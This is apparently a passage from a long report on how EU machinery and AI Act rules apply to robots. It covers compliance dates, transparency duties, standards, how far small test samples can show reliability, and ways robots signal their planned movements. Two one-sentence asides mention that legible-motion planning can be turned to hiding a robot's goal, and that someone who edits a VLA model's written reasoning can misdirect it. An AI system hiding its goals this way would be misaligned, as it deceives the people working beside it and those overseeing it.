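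Workplace safety law covers some of this. Two EU directives, the 1989 framework directive on safety at work and the 2009 directive on work equipment, require employers to assess risks, provide suitable equipment, maintain it and train the people who use it. Member states have put both into national law. Employers must also consult workers about the safety effects of new technology, whereas a deployer can meet its Article 26 duty to inform workers without hearing their views.

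Neither directive specifically requires an employer to keep an AI system's logs, give a named person authority to override it, or tell the manufacturer about a near miss. An employer's risk assessment may well lead to such measures, depending on the employer and the national inspectorate.

The gap is clearest for logs. Article 19, which the Commission must reflect in its rules, requires providers to keep only the logs they control. If the warehouse robot stores its logs on the warehouse firm's own server, the maker may have nothing to keep, and Article 26 does not require the firm to keep them. The Commission could reduce this problem by requiring makers to build protected storage into the robot. But design rules could not ensure that the person watching the robot has enough time and training.

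### When the rules start

The Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, with no transitional period in which manufacturers can choose which of the two to follow.

From that day, about 18 months before the new AI requirements are due, a notified body must assess safety systems that count as "self-evolving" against the Regulation's existing requirements. Several industry associations asked to postpone this obligation until at least 24 months after the Commission finishes the part of its guide to the Regulation that covers these systems. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed the request, and the July amendment did not change the January date.

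Industry also wanted more time for the Regulation's cybersecurity requirements, but the Commission foresaw no delay, according to the April minutes (European Commission, *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery*, 2026). Certificates that notified bodies issued under the old directive remain valid until they expire. However, where the new AI or cybersecurity requirements call for a notified body, the manufacturer needs a supplementary certificate covering those requirements.

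The table covers the robots discussed so far. One robot can appear in several rows. The rows for the warehouse robot also apply to a home humanoid that legally counts as machinery.

| Robot and AI system | Route to high-risk status | Law that sets the requirements | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot: self-evolving person detector | Product (machinery) | Machinery Regulation | General requirements from 20 January 2027; AI requirements by 2 August 2028 |
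| Warehouse robot: picking policy | Apparently none | Machinery Regulation, general requirements only | 20 January 2027 |
| Robot that assigns work according to workers' speed | Use (worker management) | AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
| Hotel robot that reads guests' emotions | Use (emotion recognition) | AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
| Surgical robot: learned policy | Product (medical devices) | AI Act, with medical device law | 2 August 2028 |
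| Toy robot that a child can ride: steering | Product (toys) | AI Act, with toy law | 2 August 2028 |
| Older system intended for public authorities, such as worker-ranking software in a city depot | Use | AI Act | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The last row comes from Article 111(2), which otherwise exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the Act's requirements began to apply. The exemption covers the whole model, so under recital 39 of the amendment, a company that lawfully sells one unit of a surgical robot before 2 August 2028 can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements. The exemption ends if the company significantly changes the system's design. Systems intended for public authorities lose it in 2030 even if their design stays the same.

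The legislators did not explain how this works for learned policies. Suppose the maker of an exempt surgical robot retrains its policy in 2029. The hardware and source code stay the same, but the new parameters may make the instrument move differently. It therefore makes sense to treat the parameters as part of the design, and retraining that noticeably changes the robot's movements as a significant change. A provider might keep an old policy to preserve the exemption, even if a retrained one would be safer.

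The exemption for older systems may not cover warehouse robots. Article 2(2) keeps Article 111 in force for machinery, but Article 111(2) exempts older systems only from the AI Act, and the AI requirements for machines will be in the Machinery Regulation. Under EU product law, each unit must normally meet the rules in force when the maker places it on the market. If a robot model went on sale in 2027, every unit sold from August 2028 would therefore have to meet the new requirements, unless the Commission includes a transitional rule in the delegated act. Robots already at work in warehouses would not need new assessments merely because the rules had changed.

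### The state of the standards

The legislators postponed the high-risk rules partly because the standards were late. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, for AI standards in May 2023. The quality-management standard, EN 18286, came more than three years later. It is not specific to any sector (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026) and supports Article 17 (announcement by BSI, the British standards body, *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management*, 2026).

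EN 18286 became a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, when the Commission's decision on it appeared in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. The standard can help a robot maker organise its work, for instance to decide who approves a new version of the person detector. It does not cover what the detector must log or how a person should be able to stop the robot, and the standards on those subjects are still in development.

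Robot makers can use the AI Act's standards too. Under the new Article 20(10) of the Machinery Regulation, high-risk AI that follows them is presumed to meet the machinery requirements on high-risk AI until machinery law has its own AI standards. This provision has little practical effect so far, because the Commission has not yet written those requirements and the only AI Act standard available concerns quality management.

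If the standards are still missing in August 2028, more makers will need a notified body. For example, if no standard covered the new human oversight requirements, the supplier of a separate, frozen person detector could not assess it without a notified body. The European Commission described the same effect for cybersecurity in April.

In April, standards bodies and the Commission's consultants were also checking about 670 machinery standards against the Machinery Regulation. The Commission planned to restrict some citations so that a standard written before the Regulation would not give a presumption of conformity with new requirements it does not cover, such as those on AI safety. The July amendment also requires the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and the product laws together.

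The drafting process has also drawn criticism. In November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Her request matters for robots because, given the presumption of conformity, the people who draft the standard on human oversight will have a large say in how much oversight a robot gets.

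### The dispute over the move

Industry mainly argued that machine makers would face two sets of rules for the same risk. Hartmut Rauen of VDMA, the German mechanical engineering association, called this "burdensome double regulation" in plasticportal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*. A company that builds a person detector into a robot would have had to manage the same collision risk under both laws, with two sets of standards. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a note from a French organisation that works on occupational risks, the expected benefit is one conformity assessment instead of two.

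That benefit is smaller than it sounds because, for Section A products, Article 43(3) already makes the AI requirements part of the assessment under the product law, so a maker does not go through two separate procedures. The amendment's recitals also differ on whether the laws overlap. According to recital 37, the Act complements product laws "without duplicating them", while recital 42 justifies the move on the ground that the Act and the Machinery Regulation "might lead to overlaps". Industry still had reasonable complaints about the cost of working with two legal texts and about notified bodies needing designation under both the Act and the product law.

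The move may not make compliance simpler. During the negotiations, VDMA wanted machinery in Section B but recommended keeping the original rules if the legislators could not agree on a substantial simplification, because a "halfway solution" might cause more confusion. Robot makers now have something close to that halfway solution, since they still need both laws and, for a time, the AI Act's standards.

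Trade unions objected to the loss of directly applicable safeguards. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026), an article by two ETUC representatives, describes a forklift whose AI emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system caused the failure. Ståhl and Romani argue that the Act already had ways to avoid duplication, and that the move leaves workers without equivalent protection until 2028.

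The delay would have happened without the move to Section B. The Act's requirements for AI in products had not yet started to apply, and the same amendment postponed them to August 2028 for Section A products too. A forklift would have had no binding AI Act logging duty before then even if machinery had stayed in Section A. The Machinery Regulation already contains some rules for self-evolving systems, and its cybersecurity requirements apply from January 2027, so Ståhl and Romani also go slightly too far when they write that it has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. However, it has nothing comparable on training data or on quality management for AI.

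Their argument is stronger for the period after August 2028. If machinery had stayed in Section A, the Act's full requirements would have protected forklift drivers from that date without any further decision. Now the drivers' protection depends on the Commission writing good rules on time. Ståhl and Romani also point out that standards "cannot replace the law", which is especially true of the interim arrangement, since it gives makers a way to show compliance but creates no duty to keep the forklift's records. They ask the Commission for a timetable with milestones and an account of how it will carry over each safeguard. This would also help manufacturers, who must design robots for 2028 without knowing the requirements.

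The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendment from the opposite side. She considers the Act's demands on high-risk AI excessive and the changes "more cosmetic than real", because they mainly give Brussels more time. This is a fair description for worker-ranking systems, whose providers gained 16 months but face largely the same requirements, and for surgical robots, whose providers gained a year. It fits machinery less well, because even if the Commission ends up writing almost the same requirements for robot makers, the firms that use the robots will not have the duties in Article 26 unless the legislators act again.

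## Transparency: what the people using a robot must be told

Article 13 of the AI Act, on transparency, will apply directly from December 2027 to systems that rank workers or read emotions, and from August 2028 to high-risk AI in surgical and toy robots. A counterpart to Article 13 for machinery is also due in August 2028. Makers of warehouse robots will face some transparency rules sooner, because the Machinery Regulation's own rules apply from January 2027.

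### What Article 13 requires

The European Commission's *Article 13* first requires high-risk systems to be designed so that their operation is "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". If a surgical robot's instrument halts and the surgeon cannot tell whether the policy has finished its planned movement or can no longer detect the tissue, the robot fails this requirement, however good its manual is. How transparent a system must be depends on the duties that the Act gives providers and deployers. A hospital must oversee the robot, monitor it and report risks, so it needs enough information to do those things.

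The rest of Article 13 is about the instructions for use, which must be "concise, complete, correct and clear" and comprehensible to deployers. They must contain at least:

- the provider's identity and contact details
- the system's intended purpose
- the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and the deployer can expect, and any circumstances that may affect them
- known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights
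- where applicable, the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output, and information that helps deployers interpret it
- when appropriate, the system's performance on particular groups of people, and details of the input, training and test data
- changes that the provider had already planned at the first conformity assessment
- the human oversight measures, including technical aids for interpreting the output
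- the computing resources the system needs, its expected lifetime, and its maintenance and updates
- where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs

The item on planned changes matters most for learned policies. If the provider of a surgical robot plans to retrain its policy every quarter and has included the plan in the conformity assessment, the hospital must be able to read about it beforehand.

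The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to use and monitor a high-risk system according to its instructions. A hospital that ignored a minimum patient weight in the manual would therefore breach the Act. This gives providers a reason to fill the manual with prohibitions, which would shift responsibility to hospitals. The main protection against that is the requirement that instructions be concise and clear.

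A parent who buys a ride-on robot for a child is not a deployer, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use. The instructions must still accompany the toy, but Article 13 requires only that deployers can understand them. Parents have to rely on toy safety law for warnings written for them.

### Who else must receive information

Article 11 requires technical documentation, which the provider writes for authorities and notified bodies. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, list its main contents as the intended purpose, design specifications, data sources, testing methods and risk management. Article 11 does not give a hospital the right to read it. If the provider's tests show that a surgical robot's control policy performs worse with smoke in the camera's view, the hospital will learn this only if the provider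 includes it in the instructions.

Article 50 concerns people who may not realise that they are dealing with AI. It has applied since 2 August 2026, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain its scope. Providers must design AI that interacts directly with people to inform them that it is AI, unless this is obvious. According to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*, the guidelines, which are not binding, list humanoid robots among interactive systems. An article on Mondaq about the earlier draft also lists robot pets, but reports that traditional industrial systems in closed settings are not covered. The provider of a warehouse robot that only picks boxes would therefore have no such duty. Article 50 also requires deployers of emotion recognition to inform the people exposed to it, so a hotel whose reception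 robot reads guests' emotions from their faces must already tell them.

The July amendment left a small gap here. Under the amended Article 2(2), Article 50 does not apply to AI that is high-risk because of its role in machinery. Suppose one model both talks to visitors in a factory and serves as the robot's high-risk person detector. Read literally, the amendment would end the duty to tell visitors that they are talking to an AI once the classification rule starts to apply in August 2028. The Commission is not required to carry Article 50 over to machinery law either. A maker can avoid the problem by using separate models for conversation and safety.

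Article 26(7) requires employers to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system at work. Employers need only say that the workers "will be subject to the use" of the system, not explain how it works. Workers whom a robot's software ranks by speed are clearly subject to it, but it is less clear whether a nurse who stands beside a surgical robot is. Article 26(11) also requires deployers to inform people if an Annex III system makes, or helps make, decisions about them. This duty could cover people the deployer does not employ, such as self-employed couriers.

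The right in the European Commission's *Article 86* applies only after a decision has been made. A worker who loses shifts because of an AI ranking can ask the employer for the "main elements of the decision" and the AI's role in it. A good answer might be that the software ranked the worker 38th of 40 by boxes moved per hour, and that a manager then cut the shifts of the bottom five. The employer does not have to explain how the model's parameters produced the ranking. Article 86 formally applies already, but workers can probably rely on it only from December 2027, when the high-risk classification for such systems takes effect.

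| Rule | Who informs whom | About what | Example | From |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider informs deployer | How to interpret and use the system | Surgical robot's policy | 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 11 | Provider informs authorities and notified bodies | Whether the system meets the requirements | Surgical robot's policy | 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Provider or deployer informs people who meet the system | That they are dealing with AI, or that it reads their emotions | Hotel reception robot | 2 August 2026 |
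| AI Act, Article 26(7) | Employer informs workers and their representatives | That the system will be used on them | Robot that ranks workers | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer informs a person affected by a decision | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Worker who loses shifts | In effect 2 December 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation, Annex III, point 1.1.6(g) | Robot informs operators | Its planned actions | Self-evolving warehouse robot | 20 January 2027 |

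### The machinery rule on planned actions

The Machinery Regulation goes further than Article 13 by mentioning a robot's reasons for its actions. In the European Union's consolidated text, point 1.1.6(g) of Annex III covers machinery with "intended fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, makers should adapt such machinery to respond to people appropriately, for instance through words or gestures, and to "communicate its planned actions" to operators in a comprehensible way, "such as what it is going to do and why".

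The wording is weaker than a right to an explanation of every movement. It appears in a section on ergonomics, which requires makers to minimise the operator's discomfort, fatigue and stress. Communicating planned actions is one of the principles they must take into account when doing so. The words "such as" also make the reason for an action an example of what a robot might communicate. A maker could argue that a light beam on the floor showing where the arm will move next is enough. An authority could reply that people become anxious when an arm keeps changing direction for no visible reason. A maker who leaves out the reasons should at least be able to justify this in the risk assessment.

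The Regulation defines operators as the people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine. The colleague who kneels near the warehouse robot to cut open a carton is not an operator, so the robot does not have to communicate its plans to them. The Regulation gives such "exposed persons" cruder protection. If the operator cannot check that the danger zone is empty, and the control system cannot prevent a start while someone is in it, the machine must give a sound or light warning before it starts.

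Point 1.1.6(g) is not limited to safety functions, unlike the machine-learning entries on the machinery list. It would therefore cover a picking policy that keeps learning during use. Whether it covers a frozen policy depends again on the meaning of "self-evolving". The narrow reading would exclude a frozen policy, which is a poor result here. People find a learned robot hard to predict mainly because they cannot read its policy, and freezing the parameters does not make the policy readable.

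The Regulation's general principles also give makers some leeway. If the state of the art does not allow a maker to meet an objective, the maker must come as close to it as possible. A robot with a separate planning model can display its current step, such as moving one box to reach another behind it. A monolithic model produces no such plan, so its maker may only be able to show the robot's next movement. A displayed plan may or may not give the true reason for a movement, depending on the technique.

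### The dispute over explainable models

Article 13 does not mention reasons so directly, and people disagree about whether it requires them. The argument that it demands explainable models runs as follows:

1. Deployers must be able to interpret a high-risk system's output.
2. To interpret an output, a person must know why the system produced it.
3. If the system is a large neural network, nobody can know this unless its designers made it interpretable or added a method that explains individual outputs.
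4. A provider may therefore not sell a high-risk system based on such a network without one of these.

Buscemi and colleagues, who map the Act to practical checks, take a view close to this one. They read Article 13 as requiring that users can understand a system's "decision-making logic". Their checks include explanations of individual outputs and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a result. They do not present the mapping as a definitive interpretation of the law. Recital 72 also gives the argument some support, since it says that deployers should be able to understand how a system works.

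The usual reply is that people can interpret a system's output and use it appropriately without knowing how the system works, if its limits and performance are documented. A nurse can interpret a thermometer without knowing how its sensor works, as long as the nurse knows what the reading means, how accurate it is and when it is likely to be wrong. Similarly, a hospital could use a surgical robot's control policy appropriately if it knew which operations the provider had tested, how often the policy failed and what a warning light meant.

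The wording mostly supports the reply. According to the European Commission's text, the instructions must describe a system's ability to help explain its output only "where applicable", which suggests that some high-risk systems have no such ability. Supporters of explainable models can answer that these words limit only what the manual must contain, not how the system must be designed, but it would be strange for the legislators to require explanations in every design and then treat them as optional in the manual. They also used "explanations" in Article 86, where they wanted a person to receive one, and chose the weaker "interpret" in Article 13.

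*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) splits Articles 9 to 15 of the Act into 87 separate requirements, which four raters classified. Only a minority directly addressed risks specific to AI, while most concerned documentation or company processes. This fits the view that the Act relies largely on documentation, but it is weak evidence about the meaning of Article 13(1), because a count of requirements does not show what any one of them means. The raters were AI engineers and researchers rather than lawyers, and Schnitzer, Auer and their co-authors all work at Siemens, which has an interest in how strict the rules are.

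Article 13 does not seem to ban opaque models, but a good manual is not always enough, because the design rule applies in addition to the rules on instructions. A surgeon who has a second to decide whether to stop an instrument needs to see where it is about to go, and an average success rate does not show that. An employer who uses a ranking system needs to know which factors lowered a worker's rank to answer a request under Article 86. Whether a system needs to explain individual outputs therefore depends on how people use it.

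No court has ruled on the question. The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, and the Commission will also have to take a position when it writes the transparency requirements for machinery.

### Sample instructions for the warehouse robot

The maker of the warehouse robot can already use Article 13's list as a guide to the coming machinery rules. The Machinery Regulation requires instructions for all machinery anyway, including for a picking policy that is not high-risk. An extract might read as follows, with invented figures:

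> **Use.** The robot picks closed boxes of up to 15 kg from shelves and places them on the conveyor. Do not use it for glass, open containers or shrink-wrapped goods. **Person detection.** The robot stops when its cameras detect a person within two metres of the arm. In our tests it detected standing adults in all 3,000 approaches, but missed 24 of 300 adults who were kneeling or crouching. We did not test it with children or in light below 150 lux. The arm moves slowly whenever the aisle gate is open, but it can still injure you. Press "pause" and wait for the steady blue light before you kneel. **Picking.** The robot dropped no boxes in 300 test picks. At 1,000 picks a day, it may still drop up to about ten. Never stand or kneel under the raised arm. **Signals.** A white beam on the floor shows where the arm will move next. A steady red light means the robot has detected a person. A flashing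 red light means a camera is dirty or faulty, so the robot may not detect you. **Stopping.** The red button stops the arm, but the gripper keeps holding the box. Do not cut the power while a box is in the air. **Daily check.** Before each shift, push the test dummy towards the arm, first upright and then lowered. If the robot does not stop both times, take it out of service and call us. **Updates.** These figures apply to software version 4.2. The start screen shows which version you have. We plan up to four updates a year and will send new figures with each one.

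The extract gives the number of misses, the conditions of the test, and an action. A sentence such as "detection performance may vary with posture" would also be correct, but nobody in the warehouse would know what to do about it. The daily check reflects another rule in the European Union's Machinery Regulation, under which users must be able to test safety functions where applicable, and makers must supply any special equipment needed for the tests.

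The Regulation requires makers to first remove or minimise hazards through design, then add protective measures, and only then inform users of the risks that remain. A maker who could reduce the detector's misses by retraining it with more images of kneeling people therefore may not simply print the warning about kneeling. If misses remain, the maker needs another protection, such as the speed limit in the extract, and that limit must be low enough to protect a worker who forgets to press "pause".

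### What 300 clean trials can show

The figure of ten dropped boxes a day may seem odd after a test without any drops. It follows from how little a short test can rule out. Let p be the probability that the robot drops a box on any one pick. If the picks are independent, the probability of 300 picks without a drop is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

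(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The test is therefore compatible with a failure rate as high as about 1%, or ten drops a day at 1,000 picks a day. This upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of clean trials. A robot with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing the test without a drop. The bound is not an estimate of the true rate, which could be far lower.

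A robot that makes 1,000 picks a day and drops one box a day on average, a rate of 0.1%, would complete 300 picks without a drop about 74% of the time. The test can hardly distinguish it from a robot that drops one box a year. A single drop in the 300 trials would raise the bound on the drop rate to about 1.6%. To lower the bound to one drop in 10,000 picks, the maker would need about 30,000 trials without a drop, or a month of work at the same pace.

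The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, and robot tests can easily violate that assumption. Suppose the maker tested the robot on only ten boxes, 30 times each. If a robot that can lift a certain box once can nearly always lift it again, the test is closer to ten trials than to 300. With ten trials and no failures, the bound is about 26%.

Even a well-designed test applies only to the conditions and software version tested. Three hundred successful picks of dry cardboard boxes provide little evidence about damp ones, and a retrained policy may fail where the old one succeeded. The drop rate also doesn't measure how serious the failures are. Most dropped boxes will land on the floor, but one may hit a person.

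Article 13 requires the provider to state the accuracy that deployers can expect and the metrics behind it, but it does not mention the number of trials or a margin of error, both of which a deployer needs. If Google DeepMind's 96% success rate on the Mercedes-Benz lines came from 50 attempts, the true rate could plausibly lie between 86% and 99.5%, whereas 5,000 attempts would narrow the range to between about 95% and 97%. A provider who writes "no failures in testing" without saying that there were only 300 trials has arguably not given "complete" and "clear" information.

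### The draft standard on transparency

A harmonised standard could settle how providers should report such results, but the one on transparency, prEN 18229-2, is not finished. A September 2026 copy of a list from Luxembourg's standards body on Portail Qualité includes it among the standards under development. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft contains terminology, requirements and guidance for organisations that place AI systems on the market. It is not specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to state how many kneeling people a robot maker should include in a test.

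Two related drafts, one on logging and one on human oversight, have reached the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies collect comments. The logging draft, CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went to enquiry on 28 May. Germany's public enquiry on the human oversight draft ran from 7 August to 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

CEN and CENELEC (2025) had aimed to make the main AI Act standards available by the last quarter of 2026. They asked for a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts, and decided to skip the final formal vote on a standard if its enquiry was positive. Providers of worker-ranking systems have a year before Article 13 applies to them, and may have to write their instructions without the transparency standard.

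## How a robot can show what it has learned and what it will do next

An overseer can learn from the instructions how a robot performed in past tests, but someone standing beside a robot arm also needs to know what it will do in the next second or two. The Machinery Regulation's rule on planned actions covers self-evolving robots from January 2027, and Article 13 of the AI Act covers high-risk AI in surgical robots from August 2028. Neither prescribes a technique, so makers can choose among lights, projected paths, deliberately obvious movements, example videos, written reasoning and alarms.

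An explanation is understandable if the operator can grasp it, faithful if it reflects the real cause of the robot's behaviour, and useful if it helps the operator decide whether to step in. It can have any of these properties without the others. Suppose the warehouse robot's arm halts in front of a shelf and the screen shows "waiting for clear path". The message is easy to understand, but if the arm halted because the picking policy could not find the box, it is not faithful, and the operator will look for an obstacle that does not exist. A message that gives the true cause is still useless if it appears too late for the operator to step in, for example after the box has fallen.

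### Signals before a movement

The simplest way to announce a movement is a light, a spoken phrase or a few words on a display. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026) compared these signals with body movements on Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics. In an online study, 210 people each watched ten clips of about ten seconds and were asked what the robot would do next. Without a signal, people were right about 14% of the time, which is no better than guessing among the six possible answers. Body movements, such as leaning into a turn or crouching to give way, raised this to 44%. Lights raised it to 58%, speech to 82% and text to 88%.

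Text had an advantage in this test because the display showed "TURNING LEFT" and one of the answer options was "Turn Left". The participants also watched the videos at home, where no forklift noise drowned out the speech and no shelf blocked the display. Cohen and colleagues accept that online videos may make explicit signals seem more effective than they are.

People's confidence did not match their accuracy. On a seven-point scale, confidence averaged about 4.7 without a signal and 4.2 with body movements, although body movements tripled the share of correct answers. When two signals contradicted each other, such as text indicating a right turn while the body leaned left, people were no less confident than with no signal. People might therefore not question a faulty signal on a real robot.

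Not everyone near the robot will be watching it. *A Service Robot's Guide to Interacting with Busy Customers* (2025) criticises earlier studies for assuming that the robot has a person's full attention. A worker cutting open a carton may notice a spoken warning but miss a light.

Showing a robot's path gives people more information than a light does. *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (2025) cites work from 2015 on showing which way a drone will fly, and from 2018 on displaying a robot's intended motion in augmented reality, where a headset or phone adds graphics to the user's view of the room. The paper itself is about what a robot can see, which may matter even more to a colleague kneeling outside the cameras' view. *A Service Robot's Guide to Interacting with Busy Customers* describes a 2021 user study in which Hetherington and colleagues found projected arrows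 more socially acceptable than flashing lights. This finding concerns people's preferences and does not show that the arrows helped them predict the robot's path better.

*Mirror Skin* (2025), a paper on showing where a robot will touch someone, notes that poor lighting can spoil a projected image and that objects can block it. A headset avoids both problems, but only for the person wearing it.

Another limit is that many learned policies plan only a moment ahead. As *FailureSpot* (2026) describes, the vision-language-action model π0 computes 50 actions at a time but carries out only the first five before computing a new set. OpenVLA computes one action at a time. If π0 moved the warehouse arm at 20 actions a second, a beam on the floor could show the next two and a half seconds, but only the first quarter of a second would be settled, because the next camera image might change the rest.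 A maker could draw the settled part as a solid line and the rest as a dotted one. With OpenVLA, the beam could show only the next small movement.

A beam driven directly by the policy's commands accurately shows where the arm is going. It doesn't show why, but the operator can still use it to decide whether to move out of the way.

### Motion that shows its goal

A robot's movement can also reveal what it will do next. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished predictable from legible motion in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*. Motion is predictable if it matches what a person who already knows the goal would expect, which usually means a short, direct path. It is legible if someone who does not know the goal can work it out early. The two can conflict. When a gripper heads straight for one of two neighbouring boxes, its path is predictable, but for the first half of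 the movement nobody can tell which box it will take.

Their model assumes that the observer expects the robot to move efficiently. If the gripper started at S and has reached Q, the observer judges the probability of each possible goal G as follows:

P(G | path so far) ∝ exp(−[C(S→Q) + C\*(Q→G) − C\*(S→G)]) × P(G)

C is the cost of the path so far, C\* is the cost of the best possible path between two points, and P(G) is how likely the goal G seemed beforehand. The expression in brackets measures the detour, which is the extra cost of the whole trip compared with the best path from the start to G. A larger detour makes G less likely. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) uses path length as the cost, which makes the formula easy to try out.

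Suppose two boxes stand 40 cm apart on a shelf one metre in front of a gripper, which faces the midpoint between them. The gripper is going to the right-hand box, but at first both boxes seem equally likely to be its target. Lengths are in units of 10 cm.

- **Direct path.** After 30 cm, the detour is zero for the right box and 0.32 for the left. The probability of the right box is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.32)), or about 58%.
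- **Legible path.** The gripper first moves diagonally until it is level with the right box. After 30 cm, the detour is 0.57 for the right box and 1.54 for the left. The probability of the right box is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.97)), or about 73%.

The legible path is less than 6 cm longer. A planner scores a whole movement by averaging this probability over time, with each moment t weighted by T − t, where T is the total duration, so earlier moments count more.

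Exaggerating a robot's motion makes its goal clearer only up to a point. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) limited how far the path could stray from the expected one and tested the results on novices. People read the robot's goal better when the motion stayed within the limit, but motion beyond it confused them and made them less confident. In a later experiment, reported in *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015), people and a robot shared a physical task, and predictable and legible motion improved performance, trust and comfort. The thesis also extended the same mathematics to deception, because a planner can use it to hide a goal as well as to show one.

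Newer methods generate legible paths with diffusion models, which produce a path by gradually refining random noise. According to *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), these methods let engineers vary how pronounced the motion is. The paper itself deals with robot arms that a person and the robot steer together. The robot must infer the person's goal because it has none of its own. Its motion shows which object it has inferred, and the share of control it takes shows how certain it is, so a person who wanted a different object can correct it early.

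Legible motion works best when the possible goals form a short list. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) assumes a finite set of target positions, which suits a robot choosing among ten boxes on a shelf but not one told to tidy the kitchen. A policy trained by imitation also copies its demonstrators, who had no reason to exaggerate their movements, so the maker would have to record legible demonstrations or add a planner that adjusts the path. Even perfectly legible motion shows only where the arm is going, not whether the person detector has registered the colleague on the floor.

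### Summaries of a learned policy

A new overseer needs to know how the robot behaves over a whole shift and in situations that come up only once a month, but nobody can watch thousands of hours of video. A policy summary is a short selection of situations, usually video clips, that shows how the policy acts when it matters most.

HIGHLIGHTS, a method from 2018, still serves as a baseline in newer studies. *From Actions to Words* (2025) describes how it works. The policy runs in simulation, and the program calculates the importance of each situation s:

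I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the policy's learned estimate of the total future reward after it takes action a in situation s. The importance of a situation is the difference between the values of the best and worst actions. In an empty aisle, the best action might have a value of 10 and the worst 8, so the importance is 2. Beside a stack of glass, the values might be 10 and −40, so the importance is 50. The program keeps the most important situations, together with the moments before and after each one. This can produce ten nearly identical clips of the same stack, so a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new situation with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps only the more important of the two.

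The importance score comes from what the policy has learned, so the summary has the same blind spots. If training never penalised passing close to kneeling people, the Q-values in that situation will hardly differ and the summary will leave out the clip an overseer most needs to see. The program also cannot select a situation that the simulation never produced. The score cannot be used at all for the warehouse robot's picking policy, which learned by imitation and has no Q-values. One alternative is to select situations by how widely the policy spreads its probability over different actions. This would show where the policy is uncertain, but not where it assigns high probability to a wrong action.

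According to a paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), such methods don't account for what the viewer already believes. An experienced picker does not need a clip of the robot avoiding glass, but may wrongly assume that the robot treats a crushed box like an intact one. The paper proposes choosing examples by how they would change the viewer's beliefs.

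User studies of summaries tend to be small. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) gave 20 people two kinds of summary, a new one and a baseline, of how a team of agents divides its tasks. They rated the new kind slightly more complete, and their other ratings did not differ significantly. A study this small could easily have missed a moderate benefit. A high rating also does not show that someone would stop a robot at the right moment.

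*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes a more demanding test. It presents a tool that lets users search an agent's behaviour instead of watching a fixed summary. Participants had to work out which event made a simulated car switch from one policy to another. In some tasks, the second policy made the car try to hit other cars. A robot maker could give overseers a similar exercise and check whether they discover that the detector misses people who kneel.

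### Explanations in words

Some vision-language-action models write out their reasoning before they act. One of them, DeepThinkVLA, takes in a camera image and an instruction, writes a few sentences about the scene and the next movement, and then computes ten actions from the image, the instruction and its own text. After those ten actions, it starts again. When told to turn on a stove, it located the stove and its knob in the image and ended its text with "Turn the knob on the stove," which an operator can understand without training.

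Researchers can test whether a robot's written reasoning is faithful by changing it and checking whether the robot's movements change too. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) did this with DeepThinkVLA in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, using ten simulated tabletop tasks and 600 attempts per condition. With correct instructions, the robot succeeded in 97.3% of attempts. When the researchers changed which objects the instruction named, success fell to 11.5%. When they kept the wrong instruction but inserted the reasoning the model writes for the correct one, success rose to 59.3%.

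Nothing else in the input named the right goal, so the text must have influenced the movements, but it did not fully determine them. Trinh and colleagues had predicted that success would return to within 5 to 15 percentage points of the original rate, but it remained 38 points below. Someone could also use the text to misdirect the robot, so the maker has to control who can edit it.

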